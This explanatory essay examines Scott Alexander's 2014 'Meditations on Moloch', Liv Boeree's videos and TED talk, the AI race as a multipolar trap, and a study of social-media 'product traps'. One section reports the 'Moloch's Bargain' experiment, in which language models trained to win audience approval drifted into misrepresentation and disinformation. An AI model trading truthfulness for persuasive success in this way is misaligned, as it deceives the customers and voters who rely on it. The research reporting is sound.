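# Moloch in popular accounts of the AI race: what videos, talks and podcasts kept and dropped from the 2014 essay

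## The 2014 essay and the multipolar trap

In writing about artificial intelligence, "Moloch" is a nickname for a system of incentives that makes people give up what they value in order to compete. The name comes from the Bible, where it is associated with child sacrifice. The modern sense comes from Scott Alexander's long blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes situations in which competitors who each act sensibly leave everyone worse off. For some years the idea circulated mainly in a small online community. Videos, a TED talk and long podcast conversations then brought it to a much larger public, often as an explanation of why companies and countries race to build powerful AI even when people in the race fear where it leads.

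A ten-minute video has to leave out most of a long essay. The 2014 essay covers more than a "race to the bottom," so the cuts may matter to the argument about AI.

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and moved to a successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. The Moloch essay appeared on the first blog on 30 July 2014. Many of its first readers belonged to the "rationalist" community, people with an interest in clear reasoning, and often in the dangers of advanced AI, who gathered on the forum LessWrong. Alexander expected this overlap. His *SSC Survey*, a questionnaire for the blog's readers from late 2014, included a question on whether they identified as Less Wrongers or "aspiring rationalists". LessWrong's own census that year drew 1,503 respondents in 27 days, according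 to *2014 Survey Results*, though the readership was surely larger, since most people skip surveys. These readers already knew some game theory, and Alexander covers the prisoner's dilemma in three sentences.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Police hold two robbers in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

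The game depends on the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes, not on the prison story, and points show that order more clearly than years in jail. The first number in each cell is your score, and the second is the other player's.

| | The other holds back | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, a paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers most often use the following payoffs. If the other player holds back, you get 3 for holding back too and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for holding back and 1 for defecting. You therefore do better by defecting, whatever the other player does. The other player faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you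 would have got 3 each if you had both held back.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), defection "strictly dominates" cooperation. The same is true for any four payoffs where temptation exceeds reward, reward exceeds punishment, and punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0.

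A player would do better by defecting even if certain that the other would hold back, so the players' trouble isn't distrust.

All this holds for a game that two people play once. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair often cooperated. The mathematician John Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. Most of the rivalries that interest Alexander go on for years, so the table is not a reliable forecast of how they will turn out.

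### Who keeps it going?

Alexander begins with a question he finds in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*: if everybody hates the system, who keeps it going? The world could be fair and its people happy, but instead it has prisons, smokestacks and asylums, and Ginsberg blames Moloch. Alexander says he doesn't believe in a demon, but he thinks picturing the system as a person is useful because it makes the reader notice that it isn't one.

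His first illustration is an imaginary country with two rules. The first is that every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, all the others must unite to kill that person. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the arrangement, but it survives because each citizen expects the rest to enforce it.

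The citizens of this country are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though Alexander doesn't say so. The system lasts only because they expect each other to keep it going. If they all came to believe that the others would quit tomorrow, nobody would have a reason to carry on with the shocks. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays even when the other side credibly promises to cooperate. The two cases call for different remedies, but Alexander gives them the same name.

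He admits that the shock country is contrived and follows it with ten more cases. He ends each one with the same point, that the better arrangement is obvious from a "god's-eye view" but nobody inside the system can reach it alone.

| Example | What the competitors are after | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A lighter sentence | The outcome both prefer |
| Dollar auction | A one-dollar bill | Far more than a dollar |
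| Fish farms | Profit | Clean water |
| Rats on an island | Survival and offspring | Art, leisure, restraint |
| Sweatshops | Low prices | Decent pay and conditions |
| Two-income families | Houses near good schools | Time at home, financial security |
| The spread of farming | Strength against other tribes | A perhaps happier life of hunting and gathering |
| Arms races | Security | Money for health, schools and roads |
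| Cancer | More copies of the cell | The body |
| Tax and regulatory competition | Businesses and jobs | Tax revenue, regulation |

The list is uneven. Arms races and fish farms are standard cases in courses on the subject. The farming example relies on Jared Diamond's claim that agriculture was the worst mistake in human history, and Alexander hedges on whether it was a mistake. The dollar auction depends on a trick rule that the second-highest bidder must also pay, so each bidder keeps raising to avoid losing what they have already bid.

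Alexander gives a separate label to four further cases: education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress. In these he sees competition too weak to ruin anybody but strong enough to block improvement, and the resulting waste can last a long time. For instance, no single scientist gains by adopting stricter statistics, because they yield fewer exciting results, but each would be content if everyone switched at once.

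### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Fish farming is the example Alexander works out in numbers. He took it from his own critique of libertarianism, written around 2012 and available as Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

A thousand identical farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none of them makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farmers install it, the water clears, and each earns $700 a month.

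One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. His waste now costs every farm $1, his own included, so Steve earns $999 and the others earn $699. They notice and begin switching off their filters too. By the time four hundred filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than he made when every farm ran a filter, and the farmers who still run filters make $300.

All these figures follow the same rule. If *k* farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

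| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

(The rows for 300 and 700 follow from the rule. The rest are Alexander's.) The farmers face a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. At every stage, the next farmer gains $299 by switching off the filter, which is the $300 saved minus $1 of damage from the farm's own waste. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700. From the 301st polluter onward, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, but the next farmer still gains by joining them.

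Steve eventually sees the problem and asks everyone on the lake to sign a Filter Pact. Everyone does except Mike, who "is sort of a jerk". Mike earns $999, the signatories earn $699, and the pact collapses the way the first arrangement did. Each farmer would like a pact, but would prefer one that binds only the other 999. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution in the FAQ is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. His real-world example is the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery, where a crew that caught less would have left more for its competitors.

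*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay as a whole assumes complete selfishness, and argues that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. The lake example allows a rough check. Suppose a 95 per cent selfish farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of their own. Switching off the filter does $999 of damage to the neighbours, which this farmer weighs as about $50, and gains the farmer $299, so the farmer still switches it off. The farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents to keep the filter on. Mild kindness towards everyone equally is therefore not enough to keep this lake clean. It may help much more where kind people also shun those who cheat, which Alexander himself counts as a sort of government.

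### Traps without schemers

Steve at least does the sums. Some of the essay's examples have nobody like him in them.

Alexander imagines the first few rats on an island full of food, with time to compose works of art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand, as many as it can feed. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging for food. Slightly more of its young survive each generation than in the other sects, and eventually no rat makes art. A sect that limits itself to two offspring per couple, out of concern for overpopulation, is outbred by the others and disappears. No rat has to plot against another, or foresee or want the result. Cancer is an even clearer example, because cells have no intentions. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows the cells around it until the body dies, which kills the tumour too.

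Selection drives these cases, since whoever keeps the sacrificed value disappears, whereas the prisoner's dilemma depends on the players' choices. The sweatshop owner's case falls between the two. He and his rivals might like to pay their workers more, but if he alone does so, his prices rise, his customers leave, and a more ruthless competitor takes over the trade.

This difference affects how each trap could be escaped. The two prisoners could escape theirs by caring enough about each other, but on the island good will would have to reach every sect and every later generation, because a single exception would eventually take over the island. The trap also isn't limited to money, which is why Alexander thinks readers who equate Moloch with capitalism understand only part of it.

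### The general form

Alexander calls all these situations multipolar traps. "Multipolar" means that there are several competitors and none of them is in charge.

1. Competitors strive for some one thing, which he calls X. It might be profit, votes, territory or offspring.
2. A chance arises to get more X by sacrificing something else of value.
3. Those who take the chance prosper. Those who refuse lose out or disappear.
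4. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more. Their relative positions are about what they were, and the value is gone.
5. The next chance arises, and the process repeats.

It stops only when "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

Second Renaissance's *Multipolar trap*, an entry in an online lexicon, traces the term to the essay and questions the need for it, since "collective action problem" already existed. The complaint is fair for the fish farm example. The economist Robert H. Frank also had a term, "positional arms race", for contests in which everybody's extra spending cancels out. Alexander doesn't claim to have discovered any game theory, and partway through the essay he calls his own examples the boring part. His contribution is the claim that markets, armies, animal populations and tumours all go through the same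 steps, and that the steps repeat.

A short definition can easily lose the repetition. *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid's entry on the AI Alignment Forum's community wiki, describes the situation as a bad Nash equilibrium. Its example is a race among scientists to write ever more grant applications. All of them lose research time, none ends up with more money, and anyone who refuses to take part is soon replaced by someone who will. The definition suits that example well, but an equilibrium is stable, while the competitors in the essay keep finding more to give up.

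Alexander worries that each new technology gives competitors another chance to trade away something they value. A coffee plantation can't replace its pickers until somebody builds a picking robot. Countries had no nuclear arms race before there were nuclear weapons, and manufacturers had far less opportunity to pollute the air before the steam engine. If he is right, traps get worse as technology improves, and the essay's examples of the prisoner's dilemma and fish farming are more closely connected to artificial intelligence than they first appear.

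Alexander lists four things that have slowed the race to the bottom so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination, meaning any arrangement that lets competitors hold back together. The essay ends by looking to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, which would share human values and permanently end the competition.

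By the spring of 2023 people were meeting the word before they had met the essay. Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023) is one blogger's attempt to make sense of a name that kept coming up in a podcast about slowing AI down. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, had been making videos on the theme, and she later took it up on her own podcast, Win-Win. The other main retellings are:

- **2021:** Very Bad Wizards, episode 221
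- **April 2023:** the physicist Max Tegmark on Lex Fridman's podcast
- **2023:** Boeree's TED talk, which she shared with fellow AI-risk readers in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*

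## Liv Boeree's videos and competition gone wrong

Liv Boeree trained as an astrophysicist and then played poker professionally until 2019, winning a European Poker Tour title and a World Series of Poker bracelet. Around 2014 a group of Swiss philosophers got her and several other players interested in measuring how much good a charity does. She later co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a non-profit that has raised more than $14 million for charities that do well on such measures, according to the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*.

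Poker had already taught Boeree some game theory. Top players try to memorise strategies from software that plays billions of practice hands against itself until it finds a strategy no opponent can exploit. Two players who both follow such a strategy are in a Nash equilibrium, the same idea that Alexander applies to lake pollution and military spending. In another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she said his essay inspired her to start making videos.

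### Beauty filters and angry headlines

Boeree's first Moloch film is about beauty filters, the Instagram software that improves a face in a photograph at the touch of a button. Summify, a site that summarises videos, lists it as *The Beauty Wars*. In her August 2022 episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, she said the film had come out nearly a year earlier, which puts it around autumn 2021. She chose a "very niche" subject because she wanted to start small.

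Boeree starts with her own attempt to build a following on Instagram, where she noticed that her pictures got more likes when she used a filter. After applying a filter to a photograph she loved, she would look back at the original and find that she no longer liked it. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too. They would all have been happier if everyone had stopped, but likes bring in followers, so a woman who only suspects her rivals of using filters still has a reason to use them herself. Boeree calls the filters "beauty weapons", and in the film she dresses as Moloch in red and black.

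This fits most of Alexander's general form. The influencers compete for followers, a new technology lets them gain more by giving up some honesty and self-respect, and once everybody has done so nobody is ahead. The weak point is his third step, in which those who refuse lose out. On Clearer Thinking, Boeree mentioned that she had gained followers by speaking out against filters. A champion poker player with a film on the subject may be able to refuse when an unknown influencer can't, but the pressure clearly isn't irresistible. Boeree accepts this, saying that some traps are harder to escape than others and that a country facing a nuclear-armed rival has far less choice than a woman choosing a photograph. Alexander's essay doesn't grade traps in this way, and would be better if it did.

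When Boeree spoke to Fridman, she was still making her second film, *The Attention Wars*, about the news media. Newspapers, platforms and individual posters all compete for attention because it brings in advertising money. A story spreads online only if people comment on it or share it, and she argues that anger makes them do so, whereas disgust and fear make them turn away. Stories that make people angry therefore crowd out the others, and even a harmless topic ends up splitting the public into two camps. Journalists report the angriest arguments from Twitter to millions of people who never use it. She suggested that Twitter could charge a subscription, because if a site earns the same from a subscriber who visits once a month as from one who visits 500 times, its owner has less reason to make it addictive.

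Boeree's claim about emotions is about half right. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles for *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012) and found that anger did help an article onto the paper's most-emailed list. Anxiety and awe helped too, so an editor who wants to be widely read has alternatives to anger. The anxiety result goes against Boeree's view of frightened readers.

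Boeree kept using beauty filters as an opening example. The episode page for the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023) lists them four minutes in, and artificial intelligence only after half an hour. AI had a much larger part in her TED talk later that year.

### Everyone stands up

Boeree's best-known illustration doesn't come from the essay. On Hear This Idea she describes a concert in a football stadium, where the sloped seating lets everybody see while sitting down. Some people at the front stand up to get a better view. The people behind them can no longer see, so they stand too, and soon everyone is standing. Nobody has an advantage any more, everyone's legs are tired, and it's too noisy to organise sitting back down.

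The economist Fred Hirsch used nearly the same picture in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where a crowd stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. The story is short and needs no payoff table, but a table helps show what kind of trap it is. Suppose that for a spectator in the middle rows, a clear view is worth 3 points and tired legs subtract 1. The unknown is how much more the spectator would see by standing up while the people in front are still sitting.

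| | Rows in front sit | Rows in front stand |
|---|---|---|
| **You sit** | 3 | 0 |
| **You stand, and the extra view is worth 2** | 4 | 2 |
| **You stand, and the extra view is worth ½** | 2½ | 2 |

The numbers are only an illustration. If the extra view is worth 2, each spectator is better off standing whatever the others do, so the spectators are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an announcer persuaded them all to sit down, they would soon stand up again, and the stadium would need stewards to keep them in their seats.

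If the extra view is worth only half a point, a spectator stands only because others are standing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if sure that the others will. One clear announcement could solve it permanently. Boeree blames the noise for the spectators' failure to sit down, which suggests she has something like this version in mind. Alexander's country of electric shocks is also an assurance game, while his lake is the other kind, so his essay already confused the two before Boeree simplified it.

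The front row doesn't fit either version. Nobody is in front of them, so the people there can see from their seats even when the rest of the stadium is standing. If they keep standing, they presumably prefer it. Boeree agreed when her host concluded that every single person ends up worse off, but the front row, who started the standing, may have lost nothing. This differs from the lake, where each farm's waste harms all the farms, including its own. Standing in the stadium only blocks the view of the people behind, so the obvious remedy is to get the front row to sit down.

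### Unhealthy competition

Boeree's definition of Moloch varies slightly. On Hear This Idea she calls it "the god of unhealthy competition or competition gone wrong". On Clearer Thinking she calls it "the God of unhealthy competition or negative sum games" and explains that people now use the name in popular culture for misaligned incentives. She considers competition healthy when each competitor's rewards match what is good for the whole, and unhealthy when they don't. Her examples of healthy competition include the Olympics and the rival teams at CERN that raced to find the Higgs boson.

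That covers more than Alexander's traps do. In a multipolar trap the competitors themselves end up worse off, which is why the farmers on the lake would welcome a rule that bound them all. But incentives can also be misaligned in a competition that benefits the competitors. Boeree worries, for instance, about drug dealers who use AI to sell as much methamphetamine as possible. Their customers and the neighbourhood would suffer, but the dealers wouldn't want anyone to make them all stop. Calling both situations Moloch obscures the fact that people in a trap may vote for a way out, while people who profit at the expense of others will fight one.

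"Negative-sum" fits the lake only loosely. In the usual sense, the players of a negative-sum game lose more in total than they win. Each filter that is turned off costs the farms $700 between them, but when the last one is off they make nothing, which is no worse than if they had never farmed. The sum is negative only compared with the clean lake. Boeree knows she is stretching the term. She also counts effects outside the game, so she considers a chess match that leaves two people better friends positive-sum. She says she prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" partly because those words don't provoke angry game theorists. Her host on Hear This Idea pointed out that a game can offer large gains from working together and still tempt somebody to defect early on, so a positive sum doesn't make a game healthy either.

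Boeree's one explicit simplification is harmless. Asked on Clearer Thinking whether a one-party state could be a case of Moloch, she said that opinions differ and that "for simplicity" she prefers to keep the term for systems with many agents competing for something. This preserves the core of the essay's general statement, which begins with "some competition optimizing for X" (quoted in insurrealist's *Rat King 1518*). It leaves out the essay's shock country, where nobody is competing for anything.

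Boeree and Alexander differ slightly on the one-party state. Boeree has heard people describe a dictatorship as the end point of the process, won by whoever was most ruthless in pursuing power. Alexander considers authoritarian rule as a way to avoid such traps, but doubts it would work because a country run that way would still have to compete with less restrained countries.

Boeree also puts more weight than Alexander does on ignorance of what rivals are doing. Her example is doping at the Olympics. If a runner thinks each of 30 rivals has only a 5 per cent chance of being a cheat, the chance that at least one is cheating is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent, and the runner can easily justify doping too. Better drug tests would help this runner, who would rather race clean against clean rivals. A runner who simply wants to win would be even keener to dope if rivals were known to be clean,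 so tests would stop that runner only through the risk of being caught.

### The mindset that starts it

Boeree says she has "extended the definition a little bit" to include the state of mind that starts a trap. In her view, this often happens when a few people are self-interested enough to do the bad thing first, and everyone else then has to follow.

This is her largest departure from the essay. Alexander's rats and cancer cells have no mindset, and Steve on the lake is hardly a villain; he is only tired of paying $300 a month. Removing the most selfish farmer would leave the next one with the same $299 to gain. Boeree's addition makes good sense in an assurance game, such as the front row of her stadium, where everyone is content until somebody spoils it.

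The addition matters because it opens up a second remedy. If a mindset causes the trouble, people could change the rules of the game, but they could also recognise what they are doing and accept a small personal loss for the good of all. Boeree recommends both, and admits that for the news media both look "equally impossible". The second is very unlikely to work in a large group. Suppose each of the thousand farmers on the lake has a 99 per cent chance of being conscientious enough to keep the filter on, whatever the neighbours do. The chance that all thousand do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The lake could survive one or two polluters if the other farmers kept their filters on anyway, but in Alexander's telling they don't.

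### A cult that wanted to win wars

Boeree usually introduces the name Moloch with a story. On Clearer Thinking she tells of a war-obsessed cult in biblical times whose members wanted military power so badly that they sacrificed their own children to Moloch. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she places them among the Canaanites or the Carthaginians, around 300 BC, and adds that nobody knows whether they existed. She then follows the name through Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), where a machine that kills its workers appears to the hero as Moloch, to Ginsberg's *Howl*. She dates the poem to the 1960s, but it came out in 1956.

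The military motive comes directly from the essay. Alexander says the history books describe Moloch as a fiery furnace into which people throw their babies "in exchange for victory in war".

Boeree's version of the story isn't in the Hebrew Bible. Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, as English Bibles usually spell the name, and sets death by stoning as the penalty. In Second Kings, King Josiah wrecks a site in a valley outside Jerusalem so that nobody can make a son or daughter pass through the fire there. Jeremiah condemns the same practice. None of these passages mentions war or says what the parents hoped to gain. In the closest story, also in Second Kings, the king of Moab is losing a siege and burns his eldest son on the city wall, and the attackers withdraw, but that story doesn't mention Molech.

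Carthage is a closer match. The Greek historian Diodorus wrote that in 310 BC, with an enemy army outside the city, the Carthaginians sacrificed two hundred children from noble families. Boeree's date may well come from this account. But Diodorus calls the god Cronus, and he explains the killings as a panicked attempt to make up for years of inferior offerings. He was writing more than two centuries later, about a people whom Greek authors rarely described favorably.

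Scholars disagree about whether Moloch was a god. In 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued that the Hebrew word originally named a type of sacrifice, as a very similar word does in Carthaginian inscriptions. George Heider and John Day wrote books in the 1980s defending the older view that the Israelites did know a god of that name. Archaeologists still argue over whether the infants whose bones were found in urns at Carthage were sacrificed or died naturally. Moloch's warlike character may owe more to John Milton, whose Moloch in *Paradise Lost* is the fallen angel who calls for open war.

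None of this damages an argument about incentives, but the story shifts the emphasis away from them. A cult that burns its children and wins its wars has made a horrible bargain, but it gets what it wanted. The bargain becomes a trap only when neighbouring peoples start doing the same and nobody wins any more wars than before. Boeree's story leaves out the neighbours. The listener remembers a group of people with a terrible obsession, which fits the mindset she has added better than it fits Alexander's lake example.

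### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Boeree's evidence about social media is her own experience and what other influencers told her. Four economists have used money to test a related claim. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) defines a trap as a product that a person chooses to use but wishes did not exist. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025.

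The experiment ran online in the summer of 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. The main TikTok analysis covers 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram one covers 235 users and 25 non-users. Each user made a series of choices that narrowed down the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate the app for four weeks. A computer then drew an offer at random. A student picked for the study would get that offer if it was above their minimum, and no deal otherwise. Overstating the minimum couldn't raise the payment and could lose the student an offer worth taking.

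The researchers asked the question in three ways. In the first, only the student would leave the app. In the second, the student would leave after all the other participants at their university had been asked to leave in exchange for money. In the third, all the participants, including the student, would leave together.

| Average value of four weeks off the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
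|---|---|---|
| Only you leave | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| You leave after the others have been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The sign changes in the last row. The average user would want a fair amount of money to quit the app alone, but would pay to have everyone quit. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app at their university.

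By the same figures, the average user is an estimated $24 worse off when everyone is on TikTok than on a campus without it. Quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. For Instagram the totals are $6 when everyone is on the app and $53 for someone who quits alone. Users therefore have a reason to stay even if they dislike the app. Among those who wished the apps away, fear of missing out was the most common reason given for staying, cited by 76 per cent of such users on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

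The middle row gets less attention and is the most awkward one for Boeree. She thinks that if the influencers could have got together at the start and seen where filters would lead, the vast majority would have refused to use them. But the average student still wanted $39 to give up TikTok after hearing that the others would be asked to leave, with about 90 per cent of them expected to comply. Students like the idea of a campus without TikTok, and many would like it even better if they could keep their own accounts. Mike took the same view of the Filter Pact. An agreement to quit would need some enforcement, and good intentions at the outset would not be enough. (Students also have friends elsewhere, who would still be on the app, and that probably accounts for part of the $39.)

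To check that students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology, Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to 272 users of map apps. Those users put a large positive value on the apps' existence. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without map apps.

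There are good reasons to treat the dollar figures with caution. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the apps more. Among the Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely were keener to see the app go, so doubt about the shutdown may have made the results understate how much students wanted the app gone.

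A four-week break from the app also differs from a world without it. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would choose such a world, compared with the 60 per cent who put a negative value on the app in the experiment. All the participants were students, surveyed during the summer holidays.

The experiment supports part of what Boeree says, since many people do use a product they wish would go away, and they use it because others do. But 40 per cent of TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users don't put a negative value on the app, so "everyone ends up worse off" is too strong. The experiment also didn't test filters, and most of the students in it are only trying to keep up with their friends, not competing for an audience as Boeree's influencers are.

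The companies are the competitors here, and the brief describes an incentive that Boeree leaves out. A platform can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X doesn't show them full threads. Neither measure improves the product for existing users.

### Moloch's Bargain

Boeree's media film is about people who compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University study what happens when a language model does the same. They take their title from Alexander's essay and use it to mean "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment", where alignment means that the model stays truthful and does no harm while it tries to win.

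El and Zou had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each item. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version the majority chose. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

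Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the new texts for false or harmful content. One sales pitch for a watch case advertised its soft silicone, a material not listed in the product description. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

The table gives results for the second form of training. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus the 50 per cent that would mean a tie.

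| Task and model | Gain in wins | What the checker looked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

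The most striking result is Qwen's on social media, where the number of posts with false information rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. This is the 188.6 per cent increase that El and Zou report in their summary. The Llama result on sales is much weaker than it sounds there. The "14.0%" rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 deceptive pitches instead of 23, and the checker's counts for the untrained model varied by more than that between runs. On social media, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

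The summary also pairs some gains and harms that come from different models. It sets the 14 per cent rise in deception beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the gain comes from a Llama model trained in the first way and the deception from one trained in the second. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from a single model.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age and income instead of life stories. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19 per cent. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effect is therefore real in some settings and depends a good deal on the audience.

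Real people judged only the sales pitches, saying which product they would be more likely to buy. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly what the simulated customers had predicted. A customer who finds no silicone in the product can return it and leave a bad review, but the training included no such consequences. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem because they have outside knowledge and can punish a lie.

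The experiment fits the middle of Alexander's general form of Moloch, where a competitor gets ahead by sacrificing something else, but it is less clear that competition causes the damage. During training, the model's only opponent was another of its own drafts. A company with no rivals could have the same problem if it trained a model to sell as much as possible. That would count as misaligned incentives under Boeree's definition, but not as a multipolar trap under Alexander's.

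A trap also requires that the gains cancel out once everyone has made the sacrifice, and El and Zou's results contain a hint of this. When they matched the two kinds of trained model against each other, one beat the other by an average of 0.2 points in sales and less than 2 points in the other tasks, while training had given each between 3 and 5 points over an untrained model. Two sellers who both train their models may therefore end up roughly level, but with more false pitches between them than when they started. To test whether they would then go on to worse practices, as Alexander predicts in his last step, the researchers would have to train rival models against each other for many rounds.

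## The 2023 TED talk and the AI race as a trap

El and Zou tested language models that compete for customers, while Boeree's TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), is about the companies that build such models. She gave it in October at a TED conference devoted to AI, and TED released the video on 9 November.

Boeree begins with competition that works, such as car makers trying to outdo each other on safety. She then discusses beauty filters and angry headlines, much as in her films, followed by plastic pollution, deforestation and greenhouse gases. She tells the story of the Moloch cult before turning to AI, so the audience has already seen the same pattern several times. In her examples, news editors sacrifice their integrity for clicks, polluters sacrifice the natural world for profit, and AI companies sacrifice safety testing as they race for computing power, funding and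 talented staff.

Boeree's central figure is a chief executive who believes their own team could build powerful AI safely. If the team goes slowly, a less careful rival may release its system first, so the executive hurries too. Investors add to the pressure because they want returns soon, whatever the company's founding mission. On Eric Topol's podcast *Ground Truths* a few months later, Boeree said that "the slow boring stuff like safety checks" suffers.

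AI fits Alexander's idea of a trap better than some of her other examples do. A plastics company can do well while the oceans fill with plastic, but a chief executive who helps to cause a worldwide catastrophe suffers along with everyone else. But this is true only of the gravest dangers. If the race only leads to more fraud or unemployment, the companies could benefit while outsiders bear the harm.

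The talk also has something close to a villain. Without naming him, Boeree quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. She told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to go for her opponents' throats at poker. Poker players have all agreed to play, but the AI race could harm people who never joined it. Still, she doesn't blame attitude alone, and said that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the same dilemma.

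She first points to precedents for a solution, such as the rescue of the ozone layer, and thinks smart regulation may help. But she thinks people inside the industry have the most influence. She wants its leaders to admit the risks and be willing to give up some of their own success for the common good. Their companies could compete to have the best security criteria or do the most alignment research, turning the race to the bottom into a race to the top. She gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind some credit for first steps, though Topol recalled her warning that these were still just words.

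### Are the leaders free to stop?

Boeree asked for feedback about the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The most detailed reply came from an alignment and game theory researcher who found nearly all of the talk "super solid". The exception was the appeal to company leaders about ten minutes in, which seemed to the researcher to suggest that everything depends on whether leaders are willing to stop playing Moloch's game. The researcher replied that willingness might achieve nothing, because a leader who tried to stop might just get fired. The researcher guessed that the cost of stopping matters more, and would have asked for conditions in which companies can afford to compete on safety.

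Eight days after the video came out, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The episode is an imperfect test of the researcher's point, since Boeree had heard that the board's complaint was more about honesty than safety. But the board had the legal right to dismiss him and still couldn't keep him out, so a safety-minded leader probably couldn't rely on formal authority either.

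### The argument, step by step

How much a competitor loses by stopping depends on how the race works, which the talk explains only in part.

1. Powerful AI is hard to make safe.
2. Whoever builds it first wins an enormous prize.
3. Speed and safety compete for the same time, staff and computers.
4. A company that slows down alone loses its place, and somebody else builds the AI anyway.
5. More competitors make all of this worse.

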